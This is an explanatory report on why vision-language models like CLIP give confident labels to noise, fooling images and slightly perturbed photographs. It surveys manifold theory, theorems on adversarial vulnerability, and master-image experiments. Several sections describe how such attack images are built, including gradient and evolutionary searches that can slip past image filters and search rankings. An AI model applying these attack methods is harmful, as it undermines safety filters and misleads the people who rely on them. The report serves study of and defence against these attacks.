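# Off-manifold images that vision-language models classify with confidence: causes, risks and defences

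## How a vision-language model turns an image into a confident label

A vision-language model is an AI system that processes images and text together. Some of these models compare an image with a piece of text and return a score for how well they match. Others take an image and a question and write an answer. Image search engines, filters that block unsafe pictures and chatbots that accept photographs depend on these models, and many such systems treat a high score as a sign that the model has recognised what the image shows. This usually works, but the same models can also give high scores to random static, to patterns that no person would connect with the label, and to photographs altered too slightly for the eye to notice.

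### Two encoders and one score

OpenAI's CLIP is the standard example of a model that compares images with texts. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim et al., 2021) describes its two neural networks, called encoders. One takes an image, the other takes a text, and each produces a list of numbers called an embedding. Both embeddings have the same length (768 numbers in one widely used version). An embedding is easiest to picture as an arrow from the centre of a sphere, because CLIP's score depends only on the arrow's direction. This cosine score is the cosine of the angle between the image's arrow and the text's arrow. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

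Radford and colleagues trained CLIP on 400 million images paired with the text that accompanied them online, rather than with category labels. For each image in a batch of 32,768 pairs, the model has to pick the matching caption, and for each caption, the matching image. Training adjusts both encoders so that the true pairs score higher and the billion or so wrong pairs score lower. This is called contrastive training. SigLIP, a later contrastive model from Google, instead learns to judge separately whether each pair matches.

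Even after training, the embeddings of a matching image and text do not point in the same direction. Freiberger, Kun and colleagues (2023) report in *Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints* that a well-matched pair scores about 0.3, where perfect alignment would score 1. They link this shortfall to the modality gap, the separation between the regions where image and text embeddings lie.

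What does the score estimate, if training goes well? Uchiyama, Yanagi and colleagues (2025), in *CLIP-like Model as a Foundational Density Ratio Estimator*, give the answer as a ratio:

P(text | image) / P(text) = exp(a · s) / Z(image)

Here s is the cosine score, a is a scaling factor, and Z is a normalising term that depends on the image but not on the text. The left side is how many times more often a text occurs with this image than it occurs in general. The image's own frequency divides out, so the score does not estimate whether the image resembles anything in the training data. The same holds for SigLIP.

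### From scores to percentages

CLIP can classify images without any further training, which is why researchers speak of zero-shot classification. The user writes a list of labels, puts each into a template such as "A photo of a dog.", and computes the image's cosine score with every sentence. The softmax function then converts the scores into shares that add up to 100%:

share of label k = exp(100 · s_k) / [exp(100 · s_1) + … + exp(100 · s_n)]

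The factor of 100 comes from CLIP. Radford and colleagues let training set the scale but capped it at 100, and Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) report in *Mind the Gap* that its final value was exactly 100. (They write it as a temperature of 1/100, which divides the scores instead of multiplying them.) *Bridging the Confidence Gap* (2026) still uses the same figure. At this scale, a label whose cosine score is 0.01 higher than a rival's gets 2.7 times the rival's share, and a label whose score is 0.05 higher gets about 148 times the rival's share.

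Freiberger and colleagues supply the numbers for a worked example. They scored ten famous paintings and, for comparison, an image of random noise against ten prompts, each giving a painting's title and artist. The results for the noise image follow.

| Title on the list | Cosine score | Softmax share |
|---|---|---|
| Mona Lisa | 0.18 | 77.8% |
| The Starry Night | 0.16 | 10.5% |
| Guernica | 0.15 | 3.9% |
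| The Kiss | 0.15 | 3.9% |
| The Last Supper | 0.14 | 1.4% |
| The Scream | 0.14 | 1.4% |
| The Birth of Venus | 0.13 | 0.5% |
| Girl with a Pearl Earring | 0.12 | 0.2% |
| Las Meninas | 0.12 | 0.2% |
| Creation of Adam | 0.12 | 0.2% |

The percentages were calculated for this report by applying the formula above to the paper's published scores. Because the paper rounds those scores to two decimals, the true share for "Mona Lisa" could be anywhere from about 56% to 90%. Throughout that range, "Mona Lisa" is still the top label for the static, even though its score is only 0.18, compared with 0.32 for the real painting and its title.

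Most of the apparent certainty comes from multiplying the scores by 100. With a factor of 1, the same ten scores would give "Mona Lisa" 10.4%, barely above an even split. The list of labels matters just as much. Freiberger and colleagues also scored the noise image against a caption that wasn't on the list, "Random noise image", and got 0.28, close to a good match. CLIP's encoders had therefore placed the image near a correct description. Adding that caption as an eleventh label would give it over 99.9% of the total.

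### Three numbers that go by the name of confidence

A zero-shot classifier's confidence is normally its largest softmax probability, as *Towards Calibrating Prompt Tuning of Vision-Language Models* (2026) defines it. This measures how well the top label matches the image relative to the other labels on the list, so a poor match can still get high confidence if the others are worse. Confidence also depends on how the model was trained. *Language as a Label* (2025) reports flatter scores over a fixed list for SigLIP than for CLIP-style models, because SigLIP's yes-or-no training didn't compare captions with each other.

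An image search engine holds the text fixed, computes the cosine score of every stored image with that text, and returns the highest-scoring image, without using softmax shares over labels. A safety filter may also use the absolute score, blocking any image whose cosine score is above a threshold. The noise image is harmless by this measure, since a search for the Mona Lisa would rank the painting far above it. But one image that Freiberger and colleagues built to match all ten titles at once (a master image) scores 0.54 or 0.55 with each title and would rank above every real painting in a search. Softmax could not give any one title much more than a third, because the titles are nearly tied. Absolute scores are also hard to interpret because a good match has no fixed value. The ten real paintings score between 0.27 and 0.33 with their own titles, so a threshold of 0.3 would accept some and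 reject others.

Generative vision-language models write their answers as text and don't produce a cosine score. Users can read the probability that the model assigned to the words of its answer, or ask it to state its confidence as a number. *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026) describes measuring this confidence as an open problem, which is harder when models write out intermediate reasoning because the probability then covers the reasoning as well as the answer.

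Neither reading is a reliable sign that the answer came from the image. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) split models' correct answers about X-rays into those that changed when the researchers masked the target area and those that did not. Google's Gemma-4-26B gave an average probability of 97.9% to the answers that depended on the masked area and 99.7% to the ones that didn't. For Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-32B, the figures were 82.3% and 93.5%. The paper did not test these differences statistically, but they were in the same direction for every model that used the image.

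Stated confidence was no more reliable in the experiments that Yang, Han and colleagues (2026) report in *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence*. They had Qwen3-VL-4B write a description of the image, a chain of reasoning and an answer, and then rate its confidence from 0 to 10. Swapping the description for a substantially different one left the distribution of ratings almost unchanged in about 40% of cases. This rose to 82 to 90% of cases in a version of the model with extra training to make its confidence match its accuracy. A rating of 9 out of 10 from such a model is therefore weak evidence about what the image shows, though these are small models working on visual mathematics problems, and larger ones may behave differently.

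### On and off the image manifold

Researchers often explain strange confident labels by saying that the image lies "off the manifold". A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 values, so it can be treated as a point in a space of 150,528 dimensions. Nearly every point in that space looks like static. Photographs occupy a thin region called the image manifold, and an off-manifold image lies outside it.

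Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, estimated how many dimensions the set of natural images has. Their method uses how quickly the number of neighbours around a point grows with the search radius. Doubling the radius doubles the number of neighbours if the points lie along a line, quadruples it if they lie on a flat sheet, and multiplies it by 2 to the power m if they fill m dimensions. From the distances between photographs in ImageNet, a large labelled collection, they estimated 26 to 43 dimensions, depending on how many neighbours they counted. They checked the method on synthetic images with at most ten free variables and got estimates of around ten.

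That supports the idea of a thin region but does not prove it. Pope and colleagues call the manifold hypothesis controversial and concede that nobody can be sure a dataset is sampled from a manifold. *Verifying the Union of Manifolds Hypothesis for Image Data* (2022) found that several separate manifolds, with different dimensions for different classes of object, fit image data better than one continuous surface.

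There is also a practical difficulty. Knowing that the region has about 40 dimensions does not tell anyone whether a particular new image lies inside it, and *When adversarial examples are excusable* (2022) describes that decision as extremely hard for natural images. Studies therefore use stand-ins:

- *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021) approximates the manifold with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image heavily and rebuilds it.
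- *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) uses generative models, one for each class of image.
- *Adversarial Spheres* (2018) avoids the problem by working with artificial data whose manifold is a sphere, so that the distance from it is known exactly.

"Off-manifold" means something slightly different in each, and a result under one definition need not carry over to another.

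"Image manifold" can also mean the part of embedding space where the encoder places natural images, which is small too. Liang and colleagues found an average pairwise cosine of 0.47 among the CLIP embeddings of 5,000 captioned photographs, whereas vectors in random directions would average about 0. *Whitening Inverts the Hierarchy* (Ahnouch and Elaachak, 2026) reports an effective rank of 95 for the 768-dimensional version of CLIP, which means that photographs differ appreciably in roughly 95 directions.

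They also compared two measures of how unusual an embedding is. One is its average cosine distance to its 20 nearest neighbours, and the other is its distance from the average embedding, after rescaling each direction by how much photographs normally vary along it. Across six encoders, the two measures ranked images similarly (an average correlation of 0.80). However, a threshold that would flag 1% of ordinary images if embeddings followed a bell curve flagged 31%. Such measures can rank images from typical to odd, but the cut-off has to be set using real data.

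An image can look ordinary but have an unusual embedding. Freiberger and colleagues altered a photograph until it matched many texts at once. It still resembled the original, but the cosine similarity between the two embeddings was only 0.29. They conclude that the altered image lies off the manifold in embedding space. They may well be right, but a low cosine shows only that the embedding moved far from that of one photograph, and it could in principle have landed among the embeddings of others. Liang and colleagues found pairs of ordinary photographs with cosines as low as 0.05.

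### Four kinds of input

The most common case is an ordinary photograph of something that is not on the list of labels, which requires no attacker. The image is on the manifold, but the list lacks the right name for it. Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Set Recognition in the Age of Vision-Language Models*, tested this by showing CLIP and five similar models 50,000 ImageNet photographs twice, once with all 1,000 class names on the list and once without the correct one, so that every answer in the second round had to be wrong. CLIP got 31,023 right in the first round. Softmax confidence separated those from the forced errors with an AUROC of 79.7%, which is the chance that a random correct answer ranks above a random forced error (50% is guessing). The raw cosine score reached 72.2%. With a softmax cut-off loose enough to keep 95% of the correct answers, more than half of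 the answers that passed were errors. The test is harsh because ImageNet contains over a hundred dog breeds, and a photograph of a missing breed still closely matches the names of similar breeds. Adding more class names did not solve the problem, as accuracy fell when the list grew.

Noise lies off the manifold in pixel space, but it hasn't been optimized to score highly with the model. Its absolute scores tend to be low, as in the table above, and it is mainly a problem for systems that rely on softmax probabilities.

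To make a fooling image, someone starts from noise or another image and repeatedly changes it to raise the score, until the model labels it confidently even though people see nothing relevant in it. Unlike plain noise, a fooling image can reach higher absolute scores than any real photograph.

A perturbed photograph comes from a similar search, except that the result must stay close to the original. Researchers express this limit as a perturbation budget, the largest change they allow to any pixel value. Colour values usually run from 0 to 255, so a budget of 8/255 lets each one move up or down by at most 8 steps, about 3% of the range. The usual method, projected gradient descent, takes a small step that raises the attacker's target score, moves any value that exceeds the budget back to the limit, and repeats. The budget is convenient but only a rough guide to what people notice. For example,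 shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel can exceed a budget of 8/255 at every sharp edge, yet hardly anyone would see the change.

Perturbed photographs can lie off the manifold even though they look like ordinary photographs. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* found that ordinary adversarial perturbations (small changes chosen to alter a model's output) almost always leave the manifold, though its experiments also produced perturbations that stay on it. *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* used an autoencoder to split perturbations into two parts. The small part along the manifold made sense to a person, for instance by opening the loops of a handwritten 8 to make it more like a 2. The larger part, off the manifold, was hard to interpret. There is also no sharp border between perturbed photographs and fooling images. For example,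 the photograph that Freiberger and colleagues altered had a perturbation budget of 15/255, larger than usual for such attacks, and shows some unnatural patterns.

An attacker's success depends on what they know about the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's weights and can calculate which way to change each pixel. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit images and read the results, or build the image against a similar model and hope that it also works on the target. Freiberger and colleagues tried both kinds of attack on the ten painting titles. With the weights, 1,000 steps from a random start produced the scores of 0.54 and 0.55. Without them, 18,000 rounds of about 31 candidates each, or more than half a million images, produced scores of 0.32 to 0.38, which were still higher than those of the real paintings. OpenAI has published CLIP's weights, so a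 system that uses CLIP unmodified is exposed to white-box attacks.

The attacker may also know about the defence and take it into account while building the image. This is called an adaptive attack, and it is a much harder test than an attack designed for an undefended model. According to *When adversarial examples are excusable*, defences that rely on adversarial examples being off the manifold have a poor record.

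## What is proved about confidence far from the training data

For one large family of neural networks, a theorem shows that confidence approaches 100% as inputs move far enough from the training data. Ideally, it would fall instead. Other theorems, about much shorter distances, show why tiny changes to an image can change how it is classified. None of these proofs covers CLIP itself, so their relevance to it depends on which of their assumptions it satisfies.

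### Why scaling an image makes a network certain

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) studies networks built from ReLUs, which pass on positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. For any fixed set of ReLUs that output zero, the score for each class is an affine function of the pixel values, meaning a weighted sum plus a constant. A network has finitely many ReLUs, so it divides the input space into finitely many regions, each with its own affine function.

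Now take almost any input x and multiply all its values by a factor α. Hein and colleagues proved that as α grows, the softmax confidence in one of the classes approaches 100%. They assume only that no two classes have identical weights within a region, which they can hardly imagine failing in a normally trained network. The proof has three steps:

1. The scaled inputs lie on a straight ray from the origin. The regions are convex, so a ray that leaves one can never come back to it. As there are finitely many regions, the ray must eventually enter one and stay there.
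2. In that last region, each class's score is a fixed slope times α, plus a constant.
3. The class with the steepest slope eventually takes the lead, and its lead keeps growing. Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so this class's share approaches 100%. Exact ties for the steepest slope occur only for exceptional inputs, which is why the theorem covers "almost" any input.

As an invented example, suppose the "cat" score in the last region is 0.5α + 1 and the "dog" score is 0.3α + 2.

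| Factor α | "Cat" score | "Dog" score | Share for "cat" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 2.3 | 31.0% |
| 5 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 50.0% |
| 10 | 6.0 | 5.0 | 73.1% |
| 30 | 16.0 | 11.0 | 99.3% |
| 55 | 28.5 | 18.5 | 99.995% |

Dividing all scores by a constant before the softmax, a common correction for overconfidence, only delays this. If the constant is 10, "cat" reaches 99.3% at a factor of 255 instead of 30. Rejecting low-confidence inputs doesn't help either, because the model assigns these inputs high confidence.

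Other designs behave differently. A radial-basis network scores an input by its distance from stored training points, and each point's influence fades as exp(−γ · distance²). Far from all of them every score is close to zero, so the classes get nearly equal shares. Hein and colleagues proved that with K classes, every share is within ε of 1/K once the squared distance to the nearest training point is at least

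(1/γ) · log(A / log(1 + Kε))

where A is the largest total difference between two classes' weights. With ten classes, γ = 1 and A = 10, every class gets between 9% and 11% beyond a distance of about 2.2. The catch, presumably, is that a legitimate new photograph can also be far from every stored one when the distance is measured in pixels. Hein and colleagues called a similar guarantee for neural networks a very important open problem.

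### Bounded pixels and bounded scores

The theorem assumes that an input can be scaled up without limit, so its guarantee doesn't hold for images, whose pixel values have a maximum. If the brightest value in an image is half that maximum, the image can be scaled by a factor of 2 at most. Hein and colleagues point this out and tested how much it matters. They scaled 10,000 images of random noise until their networks were 99.9% confident. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset) and 8.1 for one trained on small colour photographs (CIFAR-10). When they moved scaled noise back into the valid range, each of their four normally trained networks still gave over 95% confidence to at least 98.7% of the images. Even without scaling, the CIFAR-10 network averaged 82.5% confidence on smoothed noise, compared with 94.9% on real test photographs.

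CLIP differs in two further ways. The paper predates CLIP, so what follows is an inference from CLIP's design.

CLIP scales every embedding to length 1 before comparing them, so a cosine score can never exceed 1. If the image encoder were a ReLU network, its raw output would keep growing as the input moved outward along a ray, but the output's direction would converge, and so would the scores. Confidence would therefore level off at a value that need not be near 100%.

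Normalisation rules out the mechanism in the theorem, but it does not prevent near-certainty. One label's cosine score can exceed another's by at most the distance between their text embeddings. If those embeddings have a cosine of 0.8 with each other, the distance is about 0.63, which allows a lead of up to 63 after CLIP multiplies the scores by 100. In a two-way choice, a lead of 5 is enough for 99.3% confidence.

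The widely used versions of CLIP also encode images with a transformer, which is not piecewise affine because its attention layers multiply computed values together and its normalisation layers divide by the spread of their inputs. One normalisation layer comes before the first attention layer and cancels much of the effect of scaling the input. The theorem therefore cannot explain why CLIP gives confident labels to strange images.

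### Directions in which the training data do not vary

Multiplying an image by 8 moves it a long way, much further than the tiny changes used to perturb a photograph. To explain how networks respond to perturbed photographs, researchers have studied how sharply a network's output changes along directions in which its training data don't vary.

Suppose the top-left pixel is black, with value 0, in every training image. Its weight always multiplies a zero, so training never adjusts it and it keeps its random starting value. An attacker who brightens that pixel brings the random weight into play. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, proved a general version of this. Their training data lie on a flat subspace, the network has two layers, and training changes only the first. If the input has d values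 and the data leave ℓ directions unused, then with high probability the output changes along the unused directions at a rate of at least

√(kℓ / 2md)

where k of the network's m neurons are active. With half the neurons active and 90% of the directions unused, this is 0.47 per unit of distance. For comparison, an image with 150,528 values of about 1 has a length of 388, so moving it a few units is a small change. Under further conditions, Melamed and colleagues also proved that one and the same direction can flip the label of any input on the subspace.

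In this setting, simple remedies for the weakness include starting training from smaller random weights and adding a penalty that shrinks all weights at every step, including the unused ones. Melamed and colleagues tried smaller starting weights in a three-layer network trained on MNIST digits reduced to 32 dimensions. Attacks off the subspace then needed larger perturbations, but attacks along it were hardly affected.

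Haldar, Xing and Song (2024), in *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, argue that leftover random weights are not the main cause, since they fade if training continues to convergence. In their model, the data form clusters that vary in only d dimensions, but each cluster also has a small random offset in the full space of D dimensions, roughly as photographs from one camera might share a faint tint. The offset is the same for every member of a cluster, so the weights along the extra D − d directions act as an added constant during training. These weights carry no information about the signal, but an attacker can use them to change the output.

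Haldar and colleagues proved that the trained network classifies ordinary examples correctly with high probability, but that small perturbations in the extra directions can change its classification. As the gap D − d grows, the largest change needed to any one pixel shrinks towards zero, while the total Euclidean length of the perturbation levels off. This is possible because a fixed length can be spread over more pixels. A perturbation of length 1 spread evenly over 784 pixels changes each by about 9 of the 255 brightness steps. Spread evenly over 150,528 values, it changes each by less than one step.

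The theorem also gives perturbations along the data's own dimensions, and the bound on their Euclidean length is similar to the off-manifold bound or slightly smaller. Going off the manifold therefore has an advantage only when an attack limits the change to each pixel separately, as most published attacks do.

Real image datasets do have large gaps. Haldar and colleagues estimated the number of dimensions with three methods:

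| Dataset | Values per image | Local principal components | Maximum likelihood | Two nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 38 | 13.4 | 14.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 9 | 27.7 | 31.7 |

The methods disagree about which dataset has more dimensions, but every estimate is under 5% of the number of values.

Haldar and colleagues put grey borders around MNIST digits to widen the gap between the number of pixel values and the dimension of the data without adding information. Wider borders made the networks easier to attack. Haldar and colleagues also trained networks to tell dogs from churches at three resolutions. Going from 64 to 320 pixels a side multiplied the number of values by 25 but raised the estimated dimension of the data only from 29 to 31, and the higher-resolution networks were more vulnerable. Part of that effect arises because, with the same limit per pixel, 25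 times as many values allow a perturbation five times as long.

In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) also found across several datasets and network designs that attacks get easier as the number of input values rises. They leave open whether the cause is the networks' architecture or high-dimensional geometry combined with the distribution of the data.

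### Dimples in the decision boundary

*The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* proposes how training might produce this weakness. The image manifold can be pictured as a flat sheet in a room, with images of cats and dogs scattered across it. In the paper's small simulations, the boundary between the classes moved close to the whole sheet within a few rounds of training, rather than standing upright between the two groups. It then formed shallow dimples, passing just below one class and just above the other. Moving an image slightly off the sheet, up or down depending on its class, therefore takes it across the boundary.

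This account would explain why perturbations are so small and why they look like noise rather than the target class. Nobody can see the boundary in larger networks, so the evidence there is indirect. For a 50-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, the average distance from test images to the boundary fell in the first few rounds and then fluctuated, as the account predicts. However, the distance was already small at the start.

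The paper also compared attacks confined to an approximate manifold with attacks confined to the directions off it. The attacks on the manifold had to move images 3.6 to 6.2 times as far as unrestricted attacks did, while those off it needed at most 3% more distance than unrestricted ones. This looks like strong support, but most directions are off the manifold to begin with, so even a random perturbation would be nearly perpendicular to it. The paper calculates how many times longer a random perturbation should be than its part along the manifold, and compares this with real attacks:

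| Dataset | Random perturbation | Measured attacks |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 7.0 | 3.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4.9 | 5.6 |
| ImageNet | 6.5 | 5.5 |

CIFAR-10 was the only dataset on which attacks avoided the manifold more than chance would predict. The results fit the simpler idea that there are many more directions off the manifold than along it. They are weaker evidence that training makes the network especially sensitive to off-manifold directions.

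Some attacks do stay on the manifold. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* tested this with artificial images of letters. A program drew them from 1,000 fonts with random shifts, rotations and changes of size, so the manifold was known exactly. The paper searched for errors by changing those settings instead of the pixels. The misclassified images looked like plausible letters, but they were much harder to find than ordinary adversarial examples. On images of handwritten characters and clothing, where the manifold was approximate, the changes were also meaningful, such as removing the tail of an 8 or the collar of a pullover.

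The paper treats these cases as ordinary generalisation errors, and training on them improved accuracy on unaltered images. A defence that flags only off-manifold inputs would miss them.

### Fragile features that are really in the data

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that adversarial perturbations contain real information, whereas the accounts above treat most of them as foreign to natural images. In their terms, a feature is any number computed from an image. It is useful if it correlates with the correct label, and robust if that correlation survives the worst perturbation within the size limit. A useful but non-robust feature helps classify ordinary images, but an attacker can reverse its correlation with the label. Training rewards only accuracy, so it does not favour features that people can see.

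In their main experiment, they perturbed each training image until a standard network assigned it to another class, then labelled it as that class. To a person, the new training set looked mislabelled, with dogs called cats, for example. They trained a fresh network on it and tested the network on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs. On CIFAR-10, where guessing gets 10%, accuracy was 63.3% when they chose the wrong classes at random. In a harsher version, they perturbed and relabelled all images of a given class as the same wrong class, so the visible content consistently pointed to the wrong answer. Accuracy was still 43.7%, compared with 95.3% after normal training. The perturbations must have contained patterns that also help to classify real photographs.

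This account also explains transfer, since two models trained on similar data will probably learn some of the same fragile patterns. The dimpled-manifold paper lists transfer as its main open problem, but it offers its own explanation of the relabelling experiment: perturbing and relabelling the images shifts the sheet, and training on the shifted sheet gives nearly the same boundary as before. The paper calls the two views complementary and identifies off-manifold directions with non-robust features.

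That match depends on how one measures the manifold. A pattern that helps to classify ordinary photographs must vary among them, so it belongs to the true manifold even if an autoencoder discards it as fine detail. The CIFAR-10 autoencoder's rebuilt test images were on average 7.88 away from the originals, whereas an attack needed to move an image only about 0.3. Some perturbations that the paper counts as off-manifold may therefore use real but faint variation that the autoencoder failed to reproduce.

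More recent experiments suggest that both kinds of weakness exist. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, trained four more copies of a network from different random starts and checked whether attacks on the original also changed the copies' outputs. An attack that does so probably uses patterns in the data, while one that doesn't probably exploits a quirk of one set of weights. On CIFAR-10, 39.6% of successful attacks with a perturbation budget of 3/255 had little effect on the copies. At 8/255, the share fell to 0.2%.

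They also repeated the relabelling experiment, getting accuracies of 62.0% and 33.4%. When they used perturbations designed not to affect the copies, accuracy dropped to 11.3% and 7.8%, about the level of guessing. Slight shifts, rotations and colour changes also undid these perturbations, restoring the correct label in about 86% of cases. So at budgets as large as 8/255, fragile features seem to account for most successful attacks on these networks. Whether these features should be called real is still disputed. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) argues that a truly useful feature should also be sufficient for learning good general representations.

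### From small networks to large encoders

The theorems of Melamed and Haldar and their colleagues concern networks with two layers, trained to tell two classes apart. CLIP's image encoder has many layers and learned from captions. The conditions can also be surprisingly restrictive. The proof by Melamed and colleagues that one direction flips every label requires

ℓ ≥ 32(m − 1) · log(m²d)

For an image with 150,528 values, this condition allows at most about 200 neurons even if nearly every direction is unused, while a single layer of CLIP has thousands. They describe the condition as a limitation of their proof technique, so wider networks may well have the same weakness. Their bound on how steeply the output changes has no such limit, but the cases of curved manifolds and deeper networks remain open. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric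 Inequalities* (2025) studies networks with a more realistic design, but with random weights instead of trained ones.

Such proofs can show that ordinary training on data with few dimensions is enough to produce the weakness, even in a model that is highly accurate on normal images. They cannot establish how large a perturbation CLIP needs, or which of several possible mechanisms matters most in it. *On Adversarial Vulnerability of Vision-Language Models* (2026) still lists off-manifold inputs and fragile features alongside several other explanations, including the geometry of decision boundaries and large weights.

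Measurements on CLIP itself can partly fill the gap. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) built many fooling images from random noise, stopping each search once the cosine score with a prompt reached 0.6. These images spanned over 135,000 of 150,528 dimensions, compared with about 20 for natural images of one kind. The result was the same whether the prompt was "a photo of a bedroom" or a meaningless string of letters. The researchers conclude that high-scoring images fill almost the whole space, so some lie very close to any photograph.

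The measurement does not quite prove that, because it counts the directions in which a set of points spreads out, and a sparse set can spread in every direction. Three thin lines, one along each axis of a room, span all three dimensions but fill almost none of the space. Each search also began from different random noise, which already spreads in every direction. A safer estimate, based on the distances between neighbouring images, is still at least 3,450 dimensions, compared with about 45 for natural images.

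Salvatore and colleagues also worked out a simplified case in which the high-scoring images form an ellipsoid. For images with 3,072 values, the expected squared distance between a random point and the ellipsoid fell from about 500 to about 50 as the ellipsoid's dimension rose from very low to full. However, an attack budget of 8/255 allows a squared distance of only about 3, so the simplified case does not by itself explain attacks that small. They also compared 18 image classifiers and found that those with lower-dimensional sets of confident images were more robust. Their account predicts this correlation, but it would also appear if robust training lowered the dimension as a side effect.

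## Experiments that build one image to match many descriptions

The first fooling images, published in 2014, were each made to match a single label. Later experiments, on fingerprints and then on CLIP, produced individual images that each match many targets.

### Fooling images and master fingerprints

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, worked mainly with AlexNet, a network that sorts photographs into ImageNet's 1,000 classes. For each class, their program kept the image that the network had given the highest confidence. At every step it randomly altered one of these images, and the new version replaced the stored image for any class in which it got higher confidence. They tried two ways of representing an image. In one, each pixel changed independently, so the images looked like static. In the other, a small network calculated each pixel's colour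 from its position, which produced stripes, symmetry and repeated shapes.

The patterned images reached a median confidence of 88.1% across the classes, about as high as for natural photographs. Many contained a feature of their target class, such as red stitching on a white background for "baseball", but people would not have guessed the class. Images of static reached a median of only 21.6%, although they reached at least 99% for 45 classes.

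Nguyen and colleagues suspect that this happens because a classifier only learns boundaries between classes. The region it assigns to a class can be much larger than the part that real photographs occupy, and an image deep inside that region gets a confident label however odd it looks. They tried retraining the networks with fooling images as an extra class. This cut the ImageNet network's median confidence in newly evolved patterns to 11.7%, but a network for handwritten digits was just as easy to fool after 15 rounds of retraining.

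*SPOOF* (Gupta, Adami and Dolson, 2025) repeated the experiment on newer classifiers. With the original settings, static reached a median confidence of 26% on AlexNet, 29% on ResNet-50 and 95% on ViT-B/16, a transformer like the image encoders in the widely used versions of CLIP. But newer networks are not always easier to fool, since patterned images reached 91% on AlexNet and only 52% on ResNet-50.

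The idea of a master image comes from fingerprint security. A phone's small sensor captures only part of a finger, so the phone stores several partial prints and accepts a match with any of them. In *DeepMasterPrints* (2017), Bontrager, Roy and colleagues trained a network to turn 100 numbers into a realistic partial print. They then searched for the set of 100 numbers whose print matched the most people, each of whom had 12 stored partial prints.

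When the matcher was set to wrongly accept one in 1,000 comparisons between different fingers, one synthetic print matched 22.5% of people whose prints were not used in the search. An ordinary print from someone else would match about 1.2% of them, if the 12 comparisons per person were independent. At a laxer setting of one in 100, the synthetic print matched 76.7%, while an ordinary one would match about 11%.

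### Raising the lowest score

Freiberger and colleagues applied this idea to CLIP. They wanted one image that would outscore the true picture for every caption on a list, so they searched for the image x that maximises

min { s(x, c₁), s(x, c₂), …, s(x, cₙ) }

where s(x, cₖ) is the image's cosine score with caption k. They chose the minimum because an image can get a high average by matching a few captions very well and the rest badly. Suppose, as an invented example, that an image scores 0.60 with five captions and 0.20 with five others. Its average is 0.40, but it loses five searches to real pictures that score 0.30. An image that scores 0.35 with all ten captions has a lower average but wins every search.

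At each step, the search changes the image to raise the score of the caption that currently scores lowest. The scores therefore tend to end up nearly equal.

Maximising the average score can also work if something else keeps the scores close to each other. In *FoCLIP*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) did this by adding a penalty for differences between the captions' scores. They reached an average of nearly 0.66, compared with 0.54 for the best image of Freiberger and colleagues, using the same ten painting titles and the same version of CLIP. *FoCLIP* also used a different starting image and different optimisation settings, so the higher average may not be due to the objective.

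Freiberger and colleagues used three search methods, which need different levels of access to the model:

| Search method | Starting point | What the attacker needs | Scores with the ten titles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free gradient search | Random pixels | The model's weights | 0.54–0.55 |
| Gradient search near a photograph | A photograph, with a budget of 15/255 | The model's weights | 0.45–0.49 |
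| Evolutionary search | Random input to an image decoder | Only the scores | 0.32–0.38 |

Each image here has 338,688 values, which the researchers considered too many for an evolutionary search. They instead searched over 7,056 numbers that part of the image generator Stable Diffusion converts into a picture. Each round draws candidates from a normal distribution, scores them, and then shifts and stretches the distribution towards the best ones.

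The evolutionary search adapts the fingerprint method, but the CLIP images it evolves are unrecognisable, whereas the master fingerprints still look like fingerprints.

### Paintings, ImageNet classes and labels nobody targeted

Famous paintings make a clear test because CLIP has probably seen them in training and is unlikely to confuse them. The real paintings scored 0.27 to 0.33 with their own titles and 0.03 to 0.20 with the other paintings' titles. Both images from the gradient searches scored much higher than every painting. The evolved image had a smaller lead, and its score matched that of "Las Meninas" when rounded to two decimals, at 0.33.

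For a larger test, Freiberger and colleagues picked 25 ImageNet classes at random and used each method to build one image that matched all 25 labels. They compared each image's scores with those of 50 real photographs per class, or 1,250 in total. They then checked the images against the other 975 classes, which the search had not used.

| Search method | Photographs outscored, 25 targeted classes | Photographs outscored, 975 other classes |
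|---|---|---|
| Free gradient search | 99.92% | 87.3% |
| Gradient search near a photograph | 99.76% | 88.6% |
| Evolutionary search | 97.92% | 74.0% |

The three images outscored all but 1, 3 and 26, respectively, of the 1,250 photographs from the targeted classes. Average scores changed little as the number of targeted classes rose from 25 to 100. The researchers also used the search near a photograph to build ten images for each of several list lengths, up to all 1,000 classes. Even the images for the full list scored at least as high as most real photographs.

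A search engine may hold thousands of pictures of each kind of object, and the best of them will probably score higher than the best of 50. The images from the gradient searches may lead by enough to still rank first. The evolved image scored only about 0.30 with its targeted ImageNet labels, so other pictures could easily outrank it in a large collection.

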